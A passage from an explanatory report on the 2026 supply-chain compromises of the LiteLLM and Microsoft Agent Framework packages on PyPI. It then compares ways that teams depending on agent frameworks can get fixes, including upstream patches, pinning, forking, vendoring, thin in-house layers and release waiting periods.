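Callum McMahon reported the malware to PyPI (Willison, 2026). McMahon used Claude to examine a fresh download in an isolated container and to find PyPI's security address. FutureSearch then noticed that the project's GitHub repository had no release 1.82.8, which suggested someone had uploaded the package directly.

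Warning other users was harder because hundreds of bots filled the public GitHub report with comments, and then the owner's account closed it as "not planned". Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* attributes both actions to the attackers. PyPI received 13 reports through its own malware form, and a project's maintainers can't close reports made there.

### How long the LiteLLM releases were available

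LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the releases after "about 40 minutes", which would be at about 11:20. But Integrity360's timeline puts FutureSearch's discovery of the malware at 11:48, and McMahon could still download it afterwards.

PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes until the block, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first report. If PyPI counted from the first upload, the report arrived at 11:58, ten minutes after the discovery, and the block followed at 13:11. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the block at about 13:38, for a total of roughly three hours. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI imposed the block and has the records.

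LiteLLM published two user-contributed scripts that search a company's build records for the malicious versions. By default, they check only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44. If PyPI's timeline is right, a company that kept these defaults could have missed almost half an hour of infected builds. LiteLLM's written advice is safer because it covers anything installed up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted both versions.

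PyPI had quarantined the whole LiteLLM project, so for several hours people couldn't install even the clean versions from PyPI. Blocking only the two known malicious versions might have let the attackers publish a third.

LiteLLM's developers then replaced their credentials, paused new releases and hired investigators from Google's Mandiant. They also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the matching source code and found no differences. They published version 1.83.0 on March 30 using a rebuilt system that separates testing from publishing.

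The project has also adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system for replacing permanent tokens with short-lived ones, so a stolen token is useful only briefly. The system can also attach a record of how a release was made, which lets users notice a release that didn't come from the usual process.

Datadog Security Labs reports that the same campaign reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, three days later.

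### Projects that never chose LiteLLM

McMahon's employer uses LiteLLM in its product, but the malware arrived through a plugin that an engineer was using in Cursor, a code editor. The plugin, which offers tools through MCP, depends on LiteLLM, so installing the plugin's packages also installed LiteLLM 1.82.8.

LiteLLM was therefore an indirect dependency. Its developers' notice warns that agent frameworks, MCP servers and other tools could have brought it in this way. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example had these packages, all invented except LiteLLM:

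```
shop-support-agent
├── agent-toolkit, exactly 2.4.0
│   ├── litellm, 1.80.0 or newer
│   └── web-client, exactly 3.1.0
└── parcel-tracker, exactly 1.7.2
```

The shop's developer chose only the toolkit and the parcel tracker, and specified an exact version of each. The toolkit's developers chose LiteLLM and accepted any recent version. If the shop had rebuilt its agent from scratch at 11:00 on March 24, the installer would normally have picked LiteLLM 1.82.8, the newest compatible version, even though neither the shop nor the toolkit had changed any code.

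The shop's developer could read all of the agent's source code without finding LiteLLM. A list of installed packages would show it, but many developers check that list only when something breaks. To avoid installing a new release unexpectedly, the shop would have to pin the versions of its indirect dependencies as well as its direct ones, which a lock file does.

LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program and everything it needs to run, was not affected because it used fixed versions. People who built their own images that day without a fixed version could have received the malware.

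### Code that runs when Python starts

A package's code normally runs only after a program imports it, so a package that is installed but never imported usually does nothing.

One exception is that Python, when it starts, reads certain files in the folder where installed packages are kept. Packages have legitimate uses for these files, such as telling Python where to find more code, but the files can also contain instructions that Python runs immediately. LiteLLM 1.82.8 and both malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework added such a file.

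All Python programs that share an environment, meaning one set of installed packages, read the same startup files. If a developer installed a malicious release of an agent framework but never used it, the malware would still start the next time they ran an unrelated script or test in that environment. Some code editors also run Python in the background, so the malware might start without the developer running any code.

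The security company JFrog warns, according to KBY Technologies, that uninstalling the package in the usual way starts Python, which runs the malware again. Microsoft advises users to rebuild the environment from a clean copy.

### Microsoft Agent Framework, November 17

The attackers targeted `agent-framework`, a meta-package that mainly exists to install the framework's other packages together. They didn't change those packages, so developers who had installed only the ones they needed were safe.

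#### What Microsoft has confirmed

In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026), a product architect at Microsoft, confirmed on November 25 that somebody had uploaded versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 without authorization. Both contained code that steals credentials. Taylor said the malicious code was in the published packages, not the repository, and that the attack didn't affect version 1.26.0, the .NET packages or Semantic Kernel.

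Taylor tells anyone who installed either version to treat the whole machine as compromised and replace every credential it could reach. Everyone else should stay on 1.26.0 until further notice.

Microsoft hasn't explained how the attackers were able to publish. It has closed the framework's GitHub repository as a precaution, and Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on December 1 that there was still no date for reopening it. Users therefore can't look up existing bug reports there or check Microsoft's statement about the source code.

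#### What researchers found in the packages

Security companies downloaded the malicious versions before they disappeared, so their descriptions of the code don't depend on Microsoft. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report from the security company Wiz, gives the most detailed timeline. The attackers published version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08.

Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected each version within three minutes. By 21:13, the first had disappeared from PyPI and the second was the latest release. KBY Technologies considers this the most important detail, because it meant the attackers could still publish a malicious release after one had been removed. The second version used different file names, so a search for the first version's files wouldn't find it.

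Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says the attack ended at roughly 21:20, while Wiz's report says only that both versions were gone by about 21:30. The attack therefore lasted 45 to 55 minutes, and the second version was available for less than half that time.

The malware searched settings, files and other running programs for passwords and access keys. It focused on build systems and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It also tried to get new access tokens from Azure, which can issue them to a program without requiring a stored password. The second version also made a similar attempt on GitHub's build service.

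Aikido expects build systems to have been affected most. They often reinstall every package, and they hold the credentials needed to publish software or change a company's cloud services. LiteLLM's own build system was similarly exposed when it ran the malicious version of Trivy.

Some of these attempts may have failed. In the findings KBY Technologies collected, JFrog reported that one of the malware's token requests contained a mistake and would have failed, and StepSecurity hadn't confirmed that Azure issued any tokens to the attackers. But the malware could still have copied credentials already on the machine without Azure issuing a token.

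#### What they inferred about the cause

Wiz's researchers think the attackers may have built version 1.26.1 outside the project's normal process and uploaded it directly to PyPI. GitHub had no matching release, and the main branch didn't contain the malicious code. The release also lacked the source archive and matching core package version that Microsoft normally publishes at the same time.

But this describes only the last step. The attackers could have stolen a PyPI token, taken over an employee's account or found another way in. The Register suggested that someone had gained access to an administrator account for Microsoft's GitHub organization, but KBY Technologies found no confirmation. The closed repository isn't strong evidence of this, since Microsoft might close it while investigating a possible break-in.

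Attackers had already published malicious versions of another Microsoft package, durabletask, in May. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-207* (2026) attributes that attack to a compromised maintainer account. In both incidents, attackers released several versions in quick succession, with code that steals cloud credentials. Wiz hasn't linked the two, and the similarity doesn't show that the same people were responsible, because many attackers work this way.

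### The two incidents compared

| | LiteLLM | Microsoft Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|
| First malicious upload | March 24, 10:39 UTC | November 17, 20:35 UTC |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |
| Time available | 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI | 45 to 55 minutes |
| Early detection | A user whose computer crashed | Endor Labs, within three minutes |
| Runs without an import | Only 1.82.8 | Both versions |
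| Main targets | Credentials of many kinds, Kubernetes clusters | Azure and build-system credentials |
| How the attackers could publish | Credentials exposed through Trivy | Not public |
| Maintainers' finding about the source code | No malicious code in the main branch | No malicious code in the repository |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | More than 119,000 | Not public |

The November attack ended sooner, and Endor Labs detected it quickly, but a build system can install a new release seconds after it appears. Installers set to ignore releases less than a few days old would have protected users.

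### What download figures reveal about victims

Reports of both attacks cite the packages' monthly downloads, which are more than 95 million for LiteLLM and about 190,000 for `agent-framework`. These figures give an idea of how many people might have been at risk, but they mostly count downloads of clean versions on other days.

The 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions are a much better measure, though they don't represent 119,000 victims. One company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and security researchers download malware to study it. But a company can also download a package once, store it in an internal mirror and install it on many machines without contacting PyPI again.

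PyPI also used this number to estimate the share of installations that were unpinned, meaning that the installer was left to choose the latest version. The malicious versions had about 780 downloads a minute, and LiteLLM usually has around 1,700 across all versions, so PyPI put the unpinned share at 40% to 50%. This assumes that demand was average during the attack, which took place on a Tuesday around midday in Europe. Downloads may have been higher than usual then, in which case the unpinned share would be lower.

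There is no comparable number for Microsoft Agent Framework, but its usual rate of 41,000 downloads a week works out to about 180 in 45 minutes. If 40% to 50% of these were unpinned, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, about 75 to 90 would have fetched a malicious version. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower, since Microsoft's users may have different habits and demand varies during the day.

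The attackers used a free website to receive the stolen data, and according to Wiz's Read, it captured at most 50 of the malware's messages. The number of victims may differ, because one machine could send a message each time Python started, and a single message from a build server could contain the credentials for a whole company's cloud services. JFrog also found the site returning errors for too many requests, so some messages may never have reached the attackers.

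A company has to check its own records to find out whether it was affected. Taylor recommends searching build logs, lock files, container images and internal mirrors for the two malicious versions, because deleting them from PyPI didn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

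## Upstream fixes, pinning, forking and vendoring compared

Upgrading an agent framework too slowly or too quickly is risky, so teams that build on one have to decide how to get fixes and how soon to trust a new release.

### Six options for one bug

To see what each choice involves, suppose the developer of the invented online shop has found the line in the framework's adapter that turns structured tool results into empty ones.

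The developer could propose a correction to the framework's maintainers, who may accept it and publish it in a new release. This is called an upstream fix. Everyone who installs the release gets the correction, and the maintainers look after the code from then on. Until the release comes out, the shop still has the bug.

If an older release handled structured results properly, the shop could go back to that release and pin it. Pinning locks a dependency to an exact version, ideally with a checksum that reveals any change to the file. The maintainers still maintain the code, but the shop gets none of their later fixes until somebody changes the pin.

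The shop could also fork the framework, which means maintaining its own version of the project. It would correct the line there and install that version instead. Vendoring means copying the source code into the shop's own repository, often only the files the application needs. In both cases the shop becomes responsible for the code and has to bring over any later fixes from the original.

More drastically, a team can drop the framework and write a thin layer that calls the model provider's API directly. The provider maintains the API, and the team maintains everything else, including the agent loop, the parsing and the session state.

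A waiting period is a rule that makes an installer or update tool ignore releases younger than, say, seven days. It wouldn't repair the adapter, but a team can combine it with most of the other options, and it doesn't change the maintainers' work.

### Upstream fixes

LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* release notes describe a fix that few users would have made themselves, because few would have noticed the bug. LiteLLM's router, which distributes requests among models, was supposed to turn off retries in the software for one provider, Cerebras. LiteLLM dropped this setting, so the provider's software retried failed requests up to two times, its default. The release corrected the problem for everyone who installed it.

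An upstream fix also has a version number, which a scanner can compare with published advisories, but this works only if the advisories are right. In March, public sources listed Langflow 1.8.2 as safe from CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, tested that version and found it still vulnerable. They alerted the maintainers, who corrected the advisory, but a scanner using the earlier information would not have flagged the version.

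New releases can also break things. The LiteLLM release that fixed the retries removed a setting for calculating savings. An application whose developers had unknowingly relied on the two retries might also have more failed requests after the upgrade, even though LiteLLM now works as intended.

The main weakness of upstream fixes is that they may never arrive. In the study of 255 bugs that depend on a model's output, users wrote changes in 114 cases, and maintainers merged them in only 43. Some of the unmerged changes may have been poor solutions, but the users who wrote them still had the bug.

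Several of the merged changes were small. Chen and colleagues describe one that makes LangChain remove a stray label the model had put in front of a database query, and another that reminds the model to put its answer in a JSON block. Developers who are waiting for maintainers can sometimes make such changes in their own applications.

### Repairs in the application

Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026), in *SelfHeal*, studied how people had fixed 930 bugs in agents. They collected 665 cases from Stack Overflow, 180 from GitHub and 85 from Hugging Face's forums, and sorted the repairs into 23 patterns. These are some of the main ones:

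| Repair | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Add a missing step, such as retrieving documents | Most common on Stack Overflow (13.1%) |
| Pass an additional argument to a function | 9.9% on Stack Overflow |
| Change the value of a setting | Most common on GitHub |
| Change an outside resource, such as a service address or access key | Most common on Hugging Face's forums (23.3%) |
| Change a package's version, or update a reference to code that has moved | Mostly in LangChain applications |
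| Change the prompt | 5% to 7% |

Developers generally made these repairs in their own code, their installed packages or the services they used. In LangChain applications, they most often pinned a version or corrected an import after LangChain moved code to another package. Islam and colleagues link this to LangChain's frequent releases, which numbered more than 45 in 2025.

A repair in the application doesn't prove that the application was at fault, because pinning an older version can get an agent working again when the newer version has a bug. Some of the added steps also made up for features that the frameworks lacked. The researchers needed cases with a known solution and followed the collection method of an earlier study that excluded the frameworks' own repositories. Their results therefore show what developers can do without the maintainers' help, but not how often the maintainers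 should have acted.

Prompt changes were seldom the solution in these cases, even though editing the prompt is an easy first response when an agent misbehaves.

The researchers also built a program, SelfHeal, in which one AI agent proposes a repair and another criticizes it. They tested it on 37 bugs that produce a wrong result without an error message. It repaired 22 using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while the same model repaired 13 when given one attempt and no tools. The critic could see the test code, which may have helped, but the program still repaired 19 bugs without the critic.

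Gemini 3 Pro is about a year old, so current models would probably do better. Such tools could make it much easier for a team to maintain its own repairs, but each test program was a single file, and maintaining a fork of a whole framework is a much bigger job.

### Pinning

Pinning lets a team decide when its software changes, which matters even for carefully reviewed code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep researchers involving a script that depended on an unpinned package. When the script was reviewed, the package was harmless or didn't exist yet. Its author could later publish a malicious version, which the script would install and run even though nobody had changed the script.

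The same work argues that pinning and lock files would close this gap with almost no effort from the script's author. That holds when the author writes the script, but somebody has to update the pinned versions later, or the application keeps its known bugs. An application pinned to a LangChain version from early December 2025 would still have the serialization flaw that LangChain fixed later that month.

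Teams can reduce this drawback with an update tool such as GitHub's Dependabot, which detects new releases and proposes changes to the pinned versions. A developer can then run the tests before accepting a change. Some teams skip this step and accept the changes automatically, which gives up much of the protection that pinning provides.

Pinning can also lock in a bad release. A developer who created a lock file while the malicious LiteLLM release was available could have pinned that release. PyPI soon deleted it, but a company's internal mirror could have kept supplying it.

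### Forks and vendored copies

A team that vendors a framework can fix a bug the same day, without anyone's permission. It can also read the exact code it runs, which is realistic for a small library such as SmolAgents but much less so for a large framework with many dependencies. Unexpected releases can't change vendored code, and it remains available when a package index doesn't supply it, as when PyPI quarantined LiteLLM.

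*Stdlib or Third-Party* (2026) defends vendoring as a legitimate strategy and points out that Google keeps all its third-party code in its own repository. Unlike Google, a small team may not be able to afford people to maintain that code.

In open-source projects generally, developers seem to vendor code largely because they can't get an upstream fix. He, Mockus and colleagues (2026), in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, searched a very large archive of public code for copied files. Among vendored copies whose developers had explained their reasons, 70% existed because the original was broken or slow to change, or because its maintainers were unresponsive. Only 11% existed mainly to keep the code available or unchanged.

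The researchers then looked for copies of files with known vulnerabilities and found 17,314 commits (recorded changes to a repository) that had copied such a file. Vendoring accounted for 88% of these, and most of the rest came from forks and other copies that developers keep synchronized with an original.

| | Vendored copies | Forks and synchronized copies |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that copied vulnerable code | 15,163 | 1,751 |
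| The original project's exact fix appeared later | 44% | 71% |
| The vulnerable file changed later in some way | 83% | 86% |
| Median delay before the repair | 677 days | 508 days |

The true repair rate lies between the two percentages in each column, because some developers fix a flaw in their own way and others change the file for an unrelated reason. The medians cover only copies in which the researchers could observe a change, so they leave out copies that nobody touched.

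These figures don't show what share of all vendored code is vulnerable, because the researchers started from files with known flaws. Some applications may also never run the faulty part of a copied file. Ordinary dependencies get old too, and an earlier study cited by He and colleagues found that 81.5% of projects had left old ones in place. Still, a delay of almost two years is a serious concern, especially since 80% of the copied flaws with a severity score were rated 7.0 or higher.

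One likely reason for the delay is that developers don't find out about the fix. Most scanners read a project's list of declared packages, and a copied file isn't on that list. Only about 10% of vendored copies recorded where the code came from, and about 2% recorded a version. The Point Cloud Library, which processes 3D data, kept a known vulnerability for nearly nine years in code copied from the compression library zlib.

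He et al. recommend recording the source, the exact version and any local changes when copying code. They also propose scanners that compare the copied files with known vulnerable ones. These should work well for unmodified copies, but an exact comparison would miss a file with even a small edit.

Even when maintainers quickly update their copy of a library, the fix can be slow to reach the projects that depend on them. GDAL, a library for map data, contains a copy of the image library LibTIFF. GDAL's developers updated that copy three days after LibTIFF fixed a vulnerability, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL, because they had to wait for GDAL to release it.

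Somebody also appears to have forked LiteLLM after the attack. A build log from piwheels (2026), a service that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, shows a package called `unclecode_litellm` on March 26, two days after the malicious releases. Only the name suggests that it was a fork, and the log gives no reason for it. Someone who had stolen only LiteLLM's publishing credentials could not publish releases of a fork under another name. But a scanner that searches for advisories by package name could miss any flaws the fork had inherited from LiteLLM.

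### A thin layer over the provider's interface

CrewAI has partly replaced LiteLLM with direct connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini, Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, using the software those providers supply. LiteLLM remains as a fallback for more than 100 other providers. CrewAI also published a guide to removing LiteLLM completely, which mentions that PyPI quarantined the package.

The guide's reasons are fewer packages that an attacker could compromise, better performance, simpler debugging and a smaller installation. The security and debugging arguments are convincing. A crew that uses only the direct connections can run without LiteLLM, and its developer has one less layer to search when a request goes wrong. But CrewAI's developers now have to keep up with changes in several interfaces, and users of other providers still depend on LiteLLM.

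An application developer can go further and use no framework. This is reasonable for an agent that uses one model and a few tools, because the basic loop is short. It also removes the framework's hidden defaults and makes it easier to record exactly what the model receives.

The developer then has to solve problems that the framework's maintainers may have solved already. A thin layer that streams replies has to join the pieces of a tool call, a step that LangChain got wrong with Qwen3. It could also send several system messages to Gemini and lose all but the last, as AutoGen did. These mistakes would be easier to correct in a small program, but no outside users would find them first.

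*Stdlib or Third-Party* describes a compromise between writing code and vendoring it. Its zerodep project is a collection of small modules that need no outside packages, each with tests that compare its results with a reference. Using one saves the developer some work, but somebody still has to maintain it.

### Waiting periods

The idea behind a waiting period is that someone else will discover a malicious release before it gets installed. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, surveys the tools that now offer one. These are the most relevant to agent frameworks:

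| Tool | Language | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| uv | Python | Rolling wait since December 2025, with exceptions for individual packages |
| pip | Python | Fixed cutoff date since January 2026, rolling wait since April |
| Poetry | Python | Available since version 2.4.0 |
| npm | JavaScript | Available since February 2026, with an exemption list added later |
| pnpm | JavaScript | Available since September 2025, and one day by default since version 11 |
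| NuGet | .NET | Not built in, but available through Dependabot |
| Dependabot | Many | Available since July 2025, and three days by default since July 2026 |

The source for pnpm's default is mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. A fixed cutoff date excludes everything published after it, so someone has to keep moving it forward, while a rolling wait advances automatically.

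Dependabot's waiting period delays only the updates it proposes, so it doesn't stop a developer from installing a brand-new release by hand. It also wouldn't have kept the malicious LiteLLM release out of the shop's rebuilt agent. To block that release, the shop needed a lock file or a waiting period in the installer.

#### How long to wait

Nesbitt cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply-chain attacks, in which eight malicious releases were available for less than a week. AWS reports that waiting one day to install new releases would have blocked every attack on its own list. Several of those malicious releases had valid records of how they were built, so checking the records wouldn't have been enough.

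GitHub chose to have Dependabot wait three days after a release before proposing an upgrade. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known incidents and argues that a wait could have stopped most of the short-lived malicious releases. Snyk's tool waits 21 days, and users can't change this.

These lists make short waits look effective because they include only attacks that somebody discovered, often within hours. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or compromised build systems. Waiting also works only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. LiteLLM's malware, for example, was discovered when it crashed a user's computer. If all users waited, discovery would depend more on security companies and their scanners.

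Few projects had set a waiting period for Dependabot updates before GitHub made one the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April, 135 of them (9%) had set a waiting period, and none had abandoned it completely. Of the configurations with a general waiting period, 64% set it to seven days.

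The popularity of seven days isn't evidence that it is the best choice. In 43 of the 135 repositories, developers added the wait after a warning from a program that checks configurations for security problems. The researchers name zizmor as an example, and according to Nesbitt, zizmor warns by default about waits shorter than seven days. Many developers may have chosen seven days to make the warning disappear. Tanaka and colleagues stress that their study doesn't establish an ideal period.

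### Four releases and a seven-day wait

Real dates show what a seven-day wait would have done for a team that applied it to every release, with no exception for security fixes:

| Release | Available | Earliest installation after the wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, malicious | March 24, 2026 | None, because PyPI deleted both that day | No infection |
| LangChain 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, fixing the serialization flaw | By December 23, 2025 | By December 30 | Up to seven more days with the flaw |
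| Langflow 1.7.1, fixing CVE-2026-33497 | By March 20, 2026 | By March 27 | Up to seven more days with the flaw, months before the first reported attack |
| Langflow 1.9.0, fixing CVE-2026-33017 | April 14, 2026 | April 21 | Seven more days with a flaw that attackers were already using |

The wait would have prevented the LiteLLM infection. A team using uv could already have set this up, but pip didn't yet offer a rolling wait. On the day of the attack, Willison (2026) pointed pip users to a workaround that updated the cutoff date on a schedule.

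The LangChain dates are counted from December 23, when OSV published its record. If the fixed versions came out earlier, part of the wait would already have passed by then. Otherwise, the team would have spent a week with a flaw rated 9.3 after its details became public.

The wait would probably have done no harm with CVE-2026-33497, since the first reported attack was in August. But the team couldn't have known in March that it had so much time. With CVE-2026-33017, attacks had been going on for weeks when a stable fix arrived, so waiting another week would have made little sense.

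#### An exception for security fixes

A new release can fix a vulnerability or contain malware, and an installer that checks only the release's age can't distinguish the two. Teams therefore need a second rule that lets known security fixes through. Dependabot has one built in. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), the three-day wait applies only to ordinary updates, and security updates appear immediately. Dependabot also turns off the waiting periods in pnpm and Yarn when it proposes a security fix, so they don't block the fix.

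Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, automatically ends the wait for a package if the installed version has a security advisory. With other tools, a developer may have to notice the advisory and make the exception by hand.

Such an exception should require an advisory for the installed version, because an attacker can also describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. Repairs without an advisory, such as one for the shop's lost customs notice, therefore have to wait. A week's delay is usually acceptable for a bug that nobody noticed for months, and a team that needs the repair sooner can read the change and install that one release.

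#### An unmaintained vendored copy

If the team had vendored LiteLLM, LangChain and Langflow before these dates and left the copies unchanged, the malicious releases would not have affected its LiteLLM copy. Its LangChain copy would still contain the serialization flaw, unless the team had copied only files without the faulty functions.

The Langflow copy would have been in the most danger. It would still have had CVE-2026-33497 during the burst of attempted attacks in late August, and an attacker who could reach the server could have read its signing key. Most scanners wouldn't have warned the team.

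Backporting one fix wouldn't have been enough either. CrowdSec reports that Langflow strengthened the same part of its code again in version 1.9.0, and the old copy would have had several of the other flaws that attackers used this year. If the team took the median 677 days from the advisory to fix CVE-2026-33497, it would finish in January 2028.

### Matching remedies to failures

Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know where the fault is. Islam and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't answer "What's my name?" although the user had already told it. The cause was how the model interpreted the question, although it looked like a fault in the framework's memory. The agent answered correctly when the user asked "Do you know my name?", so forking the framework to repair its memory would not have helped.

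An independent log of the exact request sent to the model would have shown whether the name was there. Isolation tests run several users' sessions at once and check that no data crosses between them. They could have caught the mix-ups in Agno and the MCP development kit. Logs and tests don't repair anything, but they are useful with every option, including code that a team has written itself.

| Option | Failures it reduces | Failures it can add |
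|---|---|---|
| Upstream fix | Known bugs and vulnerabilities, for everyone who upgrades | Changed behavior, new bugs, or malware if the team installs every release immediately |
| Pinning with a lock file | Unexpected changes, incompatible versions and malicious new releases | Known bugs and vulnerabilities that remain after a fix exists |
| Forking | Bugs that the maintainers won't fix, and unwanted changes | Missed repairs, mistakes in merging, and advisories that don't match the fork's name |
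| Vendoring | The same failures as forking, and builds that fail when a package index is unavailable | Missed security fixes that scanners don't report, and growing differences from the original |
| Thin in-house layer | Faults in framework adapters, hidden defaults and indirect dependencies | The team's own mistakes in parsing, streaming and session state |
| Waiting period | Malicious or broken releases that others discover quickly | Late repairs, including security fixes if there is no exception |
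| Isolation tests | Mixed-up users and state left over from earlier tasks | False confidence if the test sessions don't really overlap |
| Independent logs | Undetected silent errors, and repairs to the wrong component | Leaks of personal data or credentials stored in the logs |
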